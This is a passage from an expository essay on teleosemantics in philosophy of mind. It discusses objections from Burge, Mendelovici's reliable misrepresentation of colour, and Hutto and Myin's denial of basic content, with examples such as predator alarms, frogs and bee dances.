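Artiga accepts this liberalism and argues that Burge begs the question by assuming that content explains nothing in simple organisms. Peter Schulte instead adopts Burge's boundary. On his version of teleosemantics, a sensory state represents something only if the system that produces it has a constancy mechanism. Patrick Butlin proposes a weaker condition, that the system using the state must have separate processes for producing behaviour and for coordinating that behaviour with the surroundings.

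Schulte's proposal shows that a teleosemanticist need not be liberal about which states count as representations, because constancy can determine which states are representations while function determines what they represent. Vicente similarly points out that perception could differ in kind from simple detection and still be a biological kind. However, under this restriction some errors no longer count as misrepresentations. If an animal's alarm goes off at every rustle and its sensory system has no constancies, a needless flight is a wasted response but involves no false representation.

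### What if nothing is red?

Millikan's reply about the alarm requires it to have been right at least occasionally. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, considers states that might be wrong every time. A test can be reliable without being valid. The SAT, an American college admission test, might give a student much the same score on every attempt and still be bad at predicting success in college. Similarly, a representation *reliably misrepresents* if three conditions hold:

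1. It attributes a certain property to things.
2. Most or all of those things lack the property.
3. It makes the same mistake whenever the circumstances are of the same type.

Colour vision might be useful even if it is inaccurate. Some philosophers think that objects reflect light in complicated ways but do not have the simple colours we seem to see. If they are right, we misrepresent ripe tomatoes as red every time we look at them. But someone who always misrepresents their car as red can still find it in a car park by looking for red. Mendelovici similarly suggests that nothing may really be sweet or bitter in the way it seems, but that we would still benefit from tasting sugary things differently from toxic ones.

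Teleological theories have trouble allowing for a representation that is useful but always inaccurate. Suppose a visual state seems to represent redness, which no object has, but actually responds to a certain way of reflecting light. Responding to that reflectance helped our ancestors recognise things and tell them apart, while redness never helped anyone because it never existed. A teleological theory therefore implies that the state accurately represents the reflectance.

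The theory could allow the error if the world had once contained colours and then lost them. Our visual states would at first still represent colours, because tracking colours helped our ancestors. But the states would now help us by tracking reflectance, so in later generations they would come to represent reflectance and the error would disappear. But Mendelovici expects real cases of reliable misrepresentation to last, because the mistakes are useful.

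She thinks this gives a theory of representation too much power. We have useful experiences of red, so if teleosemantics is true, it seems to follow that red things exist, or at least once did. We could then settle a question about the surfaces of tomatoes by studying only ourselves.

Artiga replied in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics* (2013), arguing that teleosemantics allows for most cases of reliable misrepresentation, that there is nothing objectionable about excluding the others, and that the theory is not committed to a problematic view about whether colours are real.

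The predator alarm supports Artiga on the first point. It represents a predator as present in situations that mostly lack one, and it makes the same mistake whenever the wind rustles the grass. It therefore meets all three of Mendelovici's conditions while being useful and stable. It does not need a change in the environment, because the 5 correct alarms in every 100 are enough to preserve its content. Mendelovici's argument works only against states that are never right, or whose correct uses never helped.

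Colour experience would serve a purpose without being accurate if nothing had ever been coloured. But a teleosemanticist can say that it represents reflectance, without deciding whether reflectance should be called "colour". Redness may seem simple even if reflectance is not, because a representation need not show how complicated its object is. For example, a single dot on a map can stand for a city of a million people. On this view, the usefulness of colour vision shows only that it tracks something real, not that the world contains the simple colours that some philosophers deny.

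Mendelovici anticipates the suggestion that colour experiences represent reflectance, and replies that introspection, behaviour and neuroscience also provide evidence of what a state represents. This evidence might favour a property that no object has. She uses weight to show how such evidence could arise. People can recognise a dictionary in the dark by how heavy it feels, but may wrongly infer that it will be hard to lift on the moon. She suggests that they feel heaviness as a property of the book itself, although what they detect depends on the Earth's gravity. This explains why they recognise the book and why their inference fails.

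A teleosemanticist can explain the same behaviour by saying that the hand accurately represents how hard the book is to lift here, and that the person wrongly assumes this will be true everywhere. The error is then in the inference, not the feeling. Both explanations are possible, and Mendelovici does not insist on hers. She objects to a theory that excludes her explanation before anyone has looked at the evidence. This objection has some force, since teleosemantics does exclude her explanation if the feeling gets its content directly from what it tracked in the past. The theory more easily allows consistent error in thoughts built from simpler parts. A person could be wrong about witches every time, as long as the simpler ideas that make up the idea of a witch got their contents from real things.

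### Aiming at a fly without describing one

Hutto and Myin accept that natural selection directs animals towards things. A frog's snapping is aimed at flies because flies fed its ancestors. But in their view this does not give the frog's brain state truth conditions, because the state can be shaped to respond to flies without presenting anything as a fly. To have content, a state must present the world as being a certain way, so that it can be true or false. They think that content of this kind came later, with the social practices that make language possible.

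One of Hutto and Myin's reasons resembles Fodor's point that selection does not distinguish flies from small, dark, moving things if the two always occur together. But a belief can be about something under one description and not another. For example, someone may believe that a fly is on the table without believing that a member of the order Diptera is. Hutto and Myin doubt that selection could produce such a difference.

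Hutto and Myin hold that when a frog snaps at a pellet, its response is unsuccessful and misdirected, but nothing in its brain is false. They agree with Burge that biological function does not yield truth conditions. Burge concludes that perceptual content is more than biological, whereas Hutto and Myin conclude that the most basic kinds of perception have no content.

Millikan's bee dances provide the best reply. If a dance indicates a place a kilometre beyond the nectar, the other bees fly a kilometre too far. Explaining why they miss by that distance requires Millikan's mapping rule, not just the claim that bees are directed towards nectar. The rule assigns a location to each dance, and the nectar may not be there. The dance therefore has an accuracy condition, if an accuracy condition is just a condition that a state may fail to meet.

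Hutto and Myin can accept the rule as a description of how dances and flights have varied together but deny that it makes the dance true or false. They are right that the rule does not give bees beliefs, or the ability to think of nectar under one description and not another, but perception may not require either. For simple states such as the bee's dance or the frog's response to a speck, the disagreement is partly about how demanding a notion of truth or accuracy should be. A demanding notion is more plausible for human beliefs, so teleosemantics has more to explain there.

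### How far each objection reaches

The argument from error could show that researchers assume a purpose when they speak of error, that nothing can represent without a purpose, or that purpose determines what a state represents. Mendelovici's colour example challenges only the last claim, because colour vision would still have a purpose if all its contents were false. The predator alarm example challenges only versions of that claim that base content on what usually happens or on whether a response was reasonable given the risks.

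The charge of liberalism affects theories that treat a suitable function as sufficient for representing. If a plant has functions but no representations, then having a function is not enough. This does not directly threaten any of the three conclusions, because the argument from error is meant to show only that a purpose is necessary.

If Hutto and Myin are right, basic neural states have no content for a purpose to determine. It could still be true that anything with content needs a purpose, and that researchers assume a purpose when they call a frog's response an error. But researchers who mean that the frog's brain state is false would be mistaken, because only its behaviour has gone wrong.

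Burge's mismatch would have the widest consequences. If accuracy is a standard separate from biological purpose, perceptual states could represent without having such a purpose, and vision scientists could speak of error without assuming one. However, Vicente points out that Burge does give perception a function, representing accurately, which he regards as natural but not biological. If this function counts as a purpose, one can still claim that representation needs a purpose and that error assumes one. But those claims then mean little more than that perceptions can be accurate or inaccurate, because the purpose is defined by the accuracy it was supposed to explain.
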